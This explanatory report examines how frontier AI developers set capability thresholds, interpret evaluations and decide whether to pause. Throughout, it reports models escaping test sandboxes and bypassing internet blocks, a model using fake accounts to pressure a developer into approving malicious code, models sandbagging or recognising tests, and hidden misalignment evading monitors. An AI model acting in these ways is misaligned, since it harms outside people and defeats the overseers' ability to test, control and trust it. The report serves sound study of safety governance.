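An outside study tested the definition in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

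In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold is 2 and the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, so studying the same data more carefully will not settle whether Anthropic has reached it, and the outcome depends on how the trigger is worded. A trigger that fires when a developer can no longer rule out having reached the threshold would already have fired. But Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as met only when the company determines that it has been, which allows the company to wait.

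Controlled trials can remove some of this doubt, because random assignment makes it much easier to credit the model for a difference in results. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the trial covers one task with an easily measured result, and it compares two AI models, so it cannot show how fast a whole company would progress without AI.

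### What models tend to do

Tests of propensity become more important as models become more capable. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems with wide access to sensitive work and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and hide what they are doing. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. At first a developer may be able to argue that its models lack the skill to do this. Once they have it, the developer needs evidence that they are not inclined to use it, or that monitoring and restrictions would stop them.

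A propensity test could block a model's easiest route to finishing a task and record whether it stops, asks for help or looks for a way around the barrier. A similar situation preceded the Hugging Face break-in, and a developer that had run such a test and taken the result seriously might have strengthened its containment beforehand. The test could also flag harmless persistence, such as trying a second method when the first fails, so testers have to decide which barriers a model should respect in each situation.

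Rare behaviour is the hardest to find. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, yet a million runs in real use would produce about 100 cases. More test runs would help if the model behaved the same way in tests as in use. But Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, so even many clean runs might come from a model that recognised the test.

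Developers can partly address this problem by monitoring models as they work. OpenAI's plans after the break-in included more monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Monitoring covers situations that testers didn't think to create, but it detects the behaviour only once it is happening. Finding no bad behaviour in tests or monitoring also gives little assurance about misuse, because someone who stole the model could retrain it.

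### Accidents and near misses

An accident can reveal a danger that no test was designed to detect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cites the test result for Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as two reasons for concern about increasingly capable models. By Constantin's count, OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

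A developer could turn such events into triggers by committing in advance, for example, to halt a training run or test whenever a model reaches a network it should not be able to reach, and to restart only after showing that the repair works. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to halt the training runs in which models got around the block on internet access, more than six weeks before the break-in began. Cyber testing would also have stayed on hold in July until OpenAI had shown that its repairs worked.

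Such a rule would cause frequent interruptions, because on the first day a model that slips past a block to look up a document may look much like one that is about to attack another company. Staff who expect a long stop after every report also have a reason to call an event minor or not report it. And the rule works only if somebody notices the event, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

For some harms, the first incident could be the catastrophe. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the only warning may be a series of ordinary-looking conversations. Incident triggers are therefore most useful for dangers that tend to produce many small failures before a large one, as weak containment did at OpenAI.

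### Judging the risk as a whole

Anthropic tries to consider all the evidence together in its Risk Reports. It publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Each report describes how the models might cause catastrophe, what they can do and tend to do, and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic then estimates the remaining risk and explains why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

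Anthropic introduced these reports after finding its fixed capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone do not show that the risk is high. Larger trials are too slow to settle the question.

A report that assesses a model's overall risk can reveal dangers that separate tests miss. A model might score just below the threshold for hacking, have access to sensitive systems and show some inclination to get around restrictions. No single result would activate a trigger, but the results together should worry any reader.

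The weakness is that a report need not lead to action. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could publish a report finding the risk unacceptably high and still justify releasing the model. They think this would attract less attention than a pause. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review at other times.

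Reports are also slow. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in six months. Anthropic reduces the delay by promising a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines this.

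### Broad triggers to investigate, narrow ones to decide

Combining the two kinds of trigger seems an obvious answer. A broad trigger, such as a jump in general ability, would start an investigation, and the result of a narrow test would determine the response. A false alarm would lead to some extra testing instead of a halt. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a broad trigger fires on 90 percent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones. It would fire on five harmless models for every dangerous one. Few companies would keep stopping development when most alarms are false, but many could investigate each alarm.

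But the arrangement can easily make detection worse. In the earlier example, the three narrow tests caught 64 percent of dangerous cases. The table shows different ways of adding the broad trigger, assuming that it works independently of the tests and that investigators find half of the dangers the tests missed.

| Arrangement | Dangerous cases that lead to a response |
|---|---|
| Three narrow tests alone | 64% |
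| Narrow tests, run only after the broad trigger fires | 58% |
| Narrow tests on every model, and a search for other dangers when the broad trigger fires | 80% |
| The same, with temporary restrictions during the search | 96% |

If a developer acts only when both triggers fire, it catches fewer cases than it would with the narrow tests alone, and it still misses every harm it has no test for. The broad trigger helps only when people respond to it by looking for something new. The 96 percent figure includes cases in which the restrictions end because the search found nothing, and the restrictions would also apply to many harmless models.

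Anthropic has tried to widen its triggers. Its 2023 policy used growth in effective compute to decide when to test for specific dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 it changed its threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but it would no longer have to apply those safeguards automatically. The company had concluded that the level of self-replication ability it originally considered did not justify them. That conclusion may well have been right, but the change also shows how a company can weaken a trigger by replacing a required response with further investigation.

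Anthropic handled automated research better in one respect. When it became hard to tell whether new models had crossed the old threshold, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A broad comparison of ability was enough to trigger the report, so Anthropic did not first have to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. The current policy also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

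Layering can work if a broad trigger automatically leads to a modest response and a stronger response requires narrower evidence. The developer also has to decide in advance what happens if the investigation is inconclusive. Otherwise development resumes by default, and the dangers that nobody knew how to test for are the most likely to go unaddressed.

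## Setting the alarm level and reading the result

After choosing its tests, a developer still has to decide which score should make it act and what it can conclude from the results. A model's success on a test is much easier to interpret than a failure.

### Why a low score proves little

When a model passes a test, the result sets a lower bound on what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that failing a test cannot set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to check whether the testers got the model's best performance. One of their examples is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory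 has room for. After Project Naptime gave it better tools and a better working procedure, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Nobody had retrained the model in between. A developer with an alarm level of 50 percent would not have worried about the original score, but users with better tools would have had a model well past that level. Weak elicitation misses abilities that a model already has, and better tools can bring them out after release. If that happens, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Developers therefore need to test released models again when better tools appear.

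Near misses are also hard to interpret. A model may show only some of the skills a harmful task requires, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it might learn the rest from material in the conversation (in-context learning). A model that narrowly fails every part of a task could therefore still complete the whole task.

How much a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test should reassure its developer depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting harmful help from the model. They may have a version that doesn't refuse requests and the means to retrain it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle. But the testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model, and even skilled testers may not match a state whose abilities are secret. If the threat is a misaligned model acting on its own, the testers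 have to be better than the model itself at finding out what it can do, and it might use abilities that nobody thought to look for.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems right for a quick test by a small team, but too strong for a long search by people who would probably have found the ability if it were there. The strength of a negative result depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if the model had it, which developers rarely know. They could estimate this probability by training a model to hide a known ability and counting how often their testers recover it.

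### How far below the threshold

Developers set an alarm level below the threshold to give themselves time to respond. How far below depends on how fast models are improving and how long the response takes.

Example (a), the margin. Suppose that ability doubles every 3.6 months, the recent pace of METR's time horizon, and that the required safeguards take three months to build. Ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or 1.78, in the meantime. The developer therefore has to start work when ability is at 1/1.78 of the threshold, or about 56 percent. In general,

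alarm level = threshold × 2^(−s/d)

where s is the time the safeguards take and d is the doubling time. If the safeguards take six months, ability grows 3.17-fold and the alarm belongs at about 31 percent of the threshold.

Testing and analysis also add to the delay. If a company tests its models every two months and needs another month to analyse the results, a model could pass the alarm level just after one test and the company might not know for three months. Adding three months to build safeguards makes the total delay six months, which lowers the alarm level to 31 percent.

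The company also has to lower the alarm level if progress speeds up. METR (2026) reports that its original work on time horizons found a doubling time of seven months. At that pace, a company that needs three months to put safeguards in place could have set its alarm at 74 percent of the threshold. At the current pace, the same alarm would give it only about a month and a half of warning.

The calculation assumes a measure that can keep doubling, and a test score often can't. A success rate of 60 percent, for example, cannot double. Anthropic's original threshold for self-replication was a success rate of 50 percent, and setting the alarm at 56 percent of that, or 28 percent, would be a mistake. The time horizon curve can be used to convert the alarm level into a success rate. If the threshold is a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a certain length, a model with 56 percent of the required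 time horizon would succeed on about 36 percent of those tasks if b, the steepness of the curve, is 1, and on about 24 percent if b is 2. The right alarm level depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so a developer has to measure that too.

Measurement error can exceed the margin. METR (2026) published a warning from one of the main contributors to the time horizon work that many people overstate its precision. The error in human completion times discussed earlier could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, more than the margin of 1.78 in the example. If a model's measured horizon were too low by a factor of 2.3, an alarm set at 56 percent of the threshold would go off only when the model was already 29 percent past it.

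Barnett and Thiergart's deeper objection to such margins is that an alarm level works only if a model shows some weaker, measurable ability long enough before it becomes dangerous for a test to be run in between. That interval may be shorter than expected, so that a model becomes dangerous between two tests. The warning sign may also appear at the same time as the danger, because one improvement causes both, or not appear at all. Better elicitation can increase a model's abilities suddenly without any new training, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

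These objections justify a wider margin and more frequent tests. But no margin protects against a danger that arrives without warning, so a developer also needs some safeguards in place before any test result reaches the alarm level.

### When a model never succeeds

In example (b), a model fails a task in all 20 independent tries. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model with that success rate fails each try with probability 0.86, so it would fail all 20 about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). With more tries, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so testers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1 percent.

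A success rate of 14 percent may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent tries would give about a 78 percent chance of at least one success. This matters most in hacking, where an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked and easily try again. In laboratory biology, an attempt may take weeks and use up materials, so a low success rate gives more protection.

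The 14 percent also applies only to the instructions and tools the testers used. If the instructions were bad, all 20 tries may have failed for the same reason. Running GPT-4 Turbo hundreds more times with its original tools would have given a more precise estimate of the 5 percent, but would not have revealed the 71 percent. Testers with a limited budget should therefore usually spend some of it on different methods instead of repeating one many times.

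### Models that recognise a test

Weak elicitation is the testers' failure. A more troubling possibility is that a model recognises the test and performs badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model could notice that its hacking skills are being tested and do poorly, leading its developer to adopt weaker security than the model's real abilities call for.

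Testers can try to overcome sandbagging by training the model on good answers, so that it performs at its true level. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known weaknesses in software, because people already have examples to train the model on. But it would not work for a kind of attack that no human has discovered, since nobody could supply the examples.

A model that recognises a test can also distort a test of propensity by behaving better than it would in real use. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported this kind of interpretation problem along with a real incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did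 at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model acted beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21 percent. If each run had that chance of going wrong, AISI would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual in only five runs.

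Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models recognised that they were being evaluated. Repeating the test cannot show which is right, because the models would behave well under either explanation. Testers would have to vary how realistic the situation looks and see whether the behaviour changes. That is getting harder to do safely. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, which protects outsiders but may give a model another clue that it is being tested.

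Testers can also set traps, in which a model could apparently do harm without being caught. They learn something important if the model does so, but a model that holds back may be well behaved or may have recognised the trap.

How often models hold back is uncertain. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, but acknowledged that those abilities might be stronger than it believed and that the models might recognize tests more often. METR had raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, warning that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in the tests. Even rare sandbagging would matter if the most capable models were the ones doing it, because the tests would then be least reliable for the models that most need testing.

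### Saturated and contaminated tests

A test saturates when models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. In the early 2025 talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explained why saturation is a problem for safety frameworks (Painter, 2025). He said that developers mostly argued their models were safe because the models could not yet do the dangerous thing. To support that argument, testers have to give a model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail.

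METR had built AI research tasks meant to take skilled researchers eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as people did in the first two hours. Painter thought models might soon saturate even tasks this hard, and that developers would then have to rely on monitoring, alignment and other safeguards instead.

By June 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities and concluded that doing so by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of information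 from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task.

METR (2026) relied mainly on trends and on what Anthropic told it when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication. As tests saturate, more of the evidence comes from the developer, and outsiders can check less of it.

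Comparisons with people are also becoming less useful. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people in their study on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. A test built around expert performance cannot easily measure how far a model exceeds it.

Anthropic's own best task-based tests for automated research had also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic still held that its models had not reached the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

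The evidence that replaces a saturated test can be weaker. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

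Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. A test is contaminated when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training, so it can get some of them right from memory. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, about 34 percent, have public solutions. METR draws on HCAST for its time horizon, but it is unclear how many of those 64 tasks it used.

In an extreme case, a model that remembered the answers to 34 percent of the tasks and could solve 40 percent of the rest would score about 60 percent. A developer with an alarm level of 50 percent would then respond to an ability that the model did not have. A false alarm is safer than a missed one, but the possibility of memorised answers also gives a company an excuse to dismiss an alarming score. The remedy is to keep some tasks private and compare results on public and private ones. Private tasks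 may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

### What to do about a first alarm

Example (c) is about false alarms. Suppose one model in ten is over the threshold, and a test catches 90 percent of those models but wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 models.

| | Test fires | Test stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold | 90 | 10 | 100 |
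| Under the threshold | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 225 alarms (40 percent) are correct. The test is fairly accurate, but models under the threshold are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms.

Few companies would keep halting development for alarms that are mostly false, but a 40 percent chance that a model is over the threshold is far too high to ignore. A first alarm should therefore lead to further testing and a response that is quick and cheap enough to repeat. The company might delay the release, restrict the model to a small group of staff and strengthen its protection against theft. If a model over the threshold would cause harm that only these steps would prevent, they are worth taking whenever that harm would be more than two and a half times as large as their cost.

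If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a second alarm raises the chance that the model is over the threshold from 40 to 80 percent, which would justify a much more expensive response. If the second test raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 7 percent, close to the 10 percent estimated before either test. Two tests that share the same tools or contaminated questions would make many of the same mistakes, so either result from the second test would change the estimate less.

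The table also shows that a good test can be valuable even when it finds nothing. Only 10 of the 775 models without an alarm, or 1.3 percent, are over the threshold. But this depends on the test catching 90 percent of dangerous models. If weak elicitation or sandbagging cut that to 50 percent, about 6 percent of the models without an alarm would be over the threshold, which is not much better than having no test.

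### From proving a danger to ruling it out

The numbers do not determine what a developer should do when the evidence is unclear. A policy can require the developer to act once evidence shows that a model is over the threshold, or to act unless evidence shows that it is not. Developers have moved towards the second, stricter rule, as several did over biological weapons in 2025 and OpenAI did over Astra.

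Requiring proof of danger before stopping can lead to a very different decision from requiring that danger be ruled out before continuing, even in a simple case. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 10 percent and the testers run 20 independent tries. They would need at least five successes to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is above 10 percent. With four or fewer, a developer that waits for proof of danger can continue. But a developer that has to rule out the danger cannot do so even with no successes, because the true rate could still be 14 percent. It would need 29 failures in a row.

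Under a rule that requires proof of danger, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the developer to stop, such as its safety staff, outside testers or a regulator. They usually have less time and less access to the model than the people who built it. The developer gains from weak tests, since it loses nothing in the short run if a danger goes undetected. If the developer must instead rule out the danger before it can continue, it has a reason to pay for better tests. This is fairer, because the developer has the model, the data and most of the money.

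Its weakness is that a developer may never be able to satisfy it. If every good test has saturated, no result can rule out the danger, and every new model sets off the alarm. A company under commercial pressure will then be tempted to change the rule. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a dispute over such a change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company's rewritten policy had abandoned its promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

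A developer that cannot show that a model lacks dangerous abilities can instead try to show that its safeguards are good enough, as did the companies that released models in 2025 after adding safeguards. But testing a safeguard raises the same difficulty as testing an ability, since one failed attack does not prove that every attack will fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

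### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

The hardest thing to rule out is that a model is misaligned and hiding it. Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic raised its estimate because of recent security incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

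Anthropic based its conclusion partly on the claims that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it already knew about was unlikely to do much harm. It also thought it very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere yet remained undetected. Its reasons included experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, and its alignment tests. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it had missed some misalignment.

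Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July had been low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

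METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If the risk is low because a company has learned to align its models, the next model may be safe for the same reason. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement in capability weakens the reassurance, and saturated tests make it hard to tell when models have become capable enough. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the August report, that was more capable than Mythos 5.

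METR's review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter their conclusions. Their criticism of the report's argument does not depend on wider access, but their best guess about the risk could have been different if they had been able to investigate facts that Anthropic had missed or left out.

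METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, this time for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had said in August was not yet met.

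## Who decides inside the company, and what has to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves when their models have crossed a threshold, so METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold did not oblige Anthropic to act. Whether an evaluation stops anything therefore depends on a few people in each company: those who receive the result, those who advise on it, the person who decides and anyone who can overrule that person.

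### How a test result moves through OpenAI

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every new frontier model before release. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. It also considers how good the tests were and what else it knows about the model, so the scores alone do not determine its conclusion.

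For a model over a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes how severe harm could still happen, the protections against it, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or propose stronger protections or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

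The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has named, makes the decision and can reject the group's advice and accept whatever risk remains. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without consulting it. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so to stop a bad decision, its members have to learn of it in time and choose to intervene.

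An adviser who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore cannot hold it back. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, proposed giving each of the four groups in the process a veto over risky releases and over continuing development past a checkpoint. Each group would also have an emergency button to halt work at once. The commentary cited the Challenger space shuttle launch, where engineers could advise against launching but could not block it, and the people who decided were under political pressure.

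Giving each reviewer a veto would stop a larger share of dangerous models, but also a larger share of harmless ones. Suppose each of four reviewers independently objects to half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. At least one reviewer would object to 94 percent of the dangerous models and 34 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers who read the same two reports would not be independent, so in practice vetoes would raise both shares by less.

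The advice also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence, and the chief executive decides what resources they get. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### What stops at High and at Critical

OpenAI must not release a model rated High until it has good enough safeguards. It needs stronger security earlier, while it is still developing the model. If the model is rated High for cyber ability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company, though this rule probably would not cover a test such as ExploitGym. For automated AI research, the only measure OpenAI lists at High is stronger security.

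If a model is rated Critical in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks, the company has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has written these down. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so presumably they also have to be working.

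*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this exit condition circular. It argues that outsiders would learn nothing even if OpenAI followed the process perfectly, because the company has never published the standard. "Circular" is a little strong, since OpenAI could write a demanding standard and hold itself to it, but it would be writing the rule for restarting its own work while the stop was costing it money. The safeguards for High models raise a similar problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it very unclear how much assurance the protections against misuse have to provide.

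In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company had settled on a Critical rating by the time it released Astra in September with stronger protections.

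Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has also given staff a faster way to stop work. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. If they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff who looked into an alert had been free to advise that the test continue.

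OpenAI wants to apply similar reasoning to whole training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this regular practice.

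New laws have changed the decision procedure less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it has no explicit requirement to stop development like the Preparedness Framework's at the Critical level. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides.

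### How firm the promises are

When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alarm levels, which the company calls alert thresholds, staff assess how close the model is to the dangerous level itself and draw up a response plan. The alert alone does not delay a release, but before the company makes a model that has reached the dangerous level generally available, a corporate governance body must accept a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The September 2025 version of the framework extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

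METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development among the features that company policies share. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined how much such commitments bind a company. Their study for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, compared the frameworks of twelve developers.

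Two researchers first scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 50 percent if it covered the practice moderately well but left important gaps, and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. The study's model policy on pauses would commit a company to stop development or release if it could not achieve the safeguards that a threshold requires, and to stay stopped until it could.

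Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as a pause, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. A company that promises only to consider pausing can keep that promise without ever pausing. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and Google DeepMind at 20. On governance, which includes decision-making and independent checks, Anthropic scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35 and Google DeepMind 12.

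The median score for governance was 20 percent, but a company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 75 percent. Most developers could therefore define who decides far more clearly by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company could score well by making detailed promises and then breaking them, and a careful company would score badly if its framework was brief. Anthropic's leading score is also out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of its policy that still contained a promise to pause.

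### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It later described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

The promise always had an exception for dangerous competitors, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also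 make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. The table summarises both for the four thresholds in version 3.4 of the policy.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plans | Its recommendation for all developers |
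|---|---|---|
| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve current filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
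| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage |
| Automated research | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and outside review | Strong arguments about users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

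Anthropic's own plans consist of safeguards, research and reports, and do not include stopping development. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not carry them out.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic says it would still delay development, but only if it has a clear lead over other developers and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. A dangerous model therefore does not require a delay if a rival is close behind. Anthropic also aims to follow its own industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If a rival has more effective safeguards, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match them if it can do so at a similar cost.

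### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead. It also thought that its thresholds had been too ambiguous to make a strong case for action by others, and that governments had moved slowly. It said the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for a single company, and cited as an example a RAND report which found that security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

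Another reason was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That could have misled the public about the risk.

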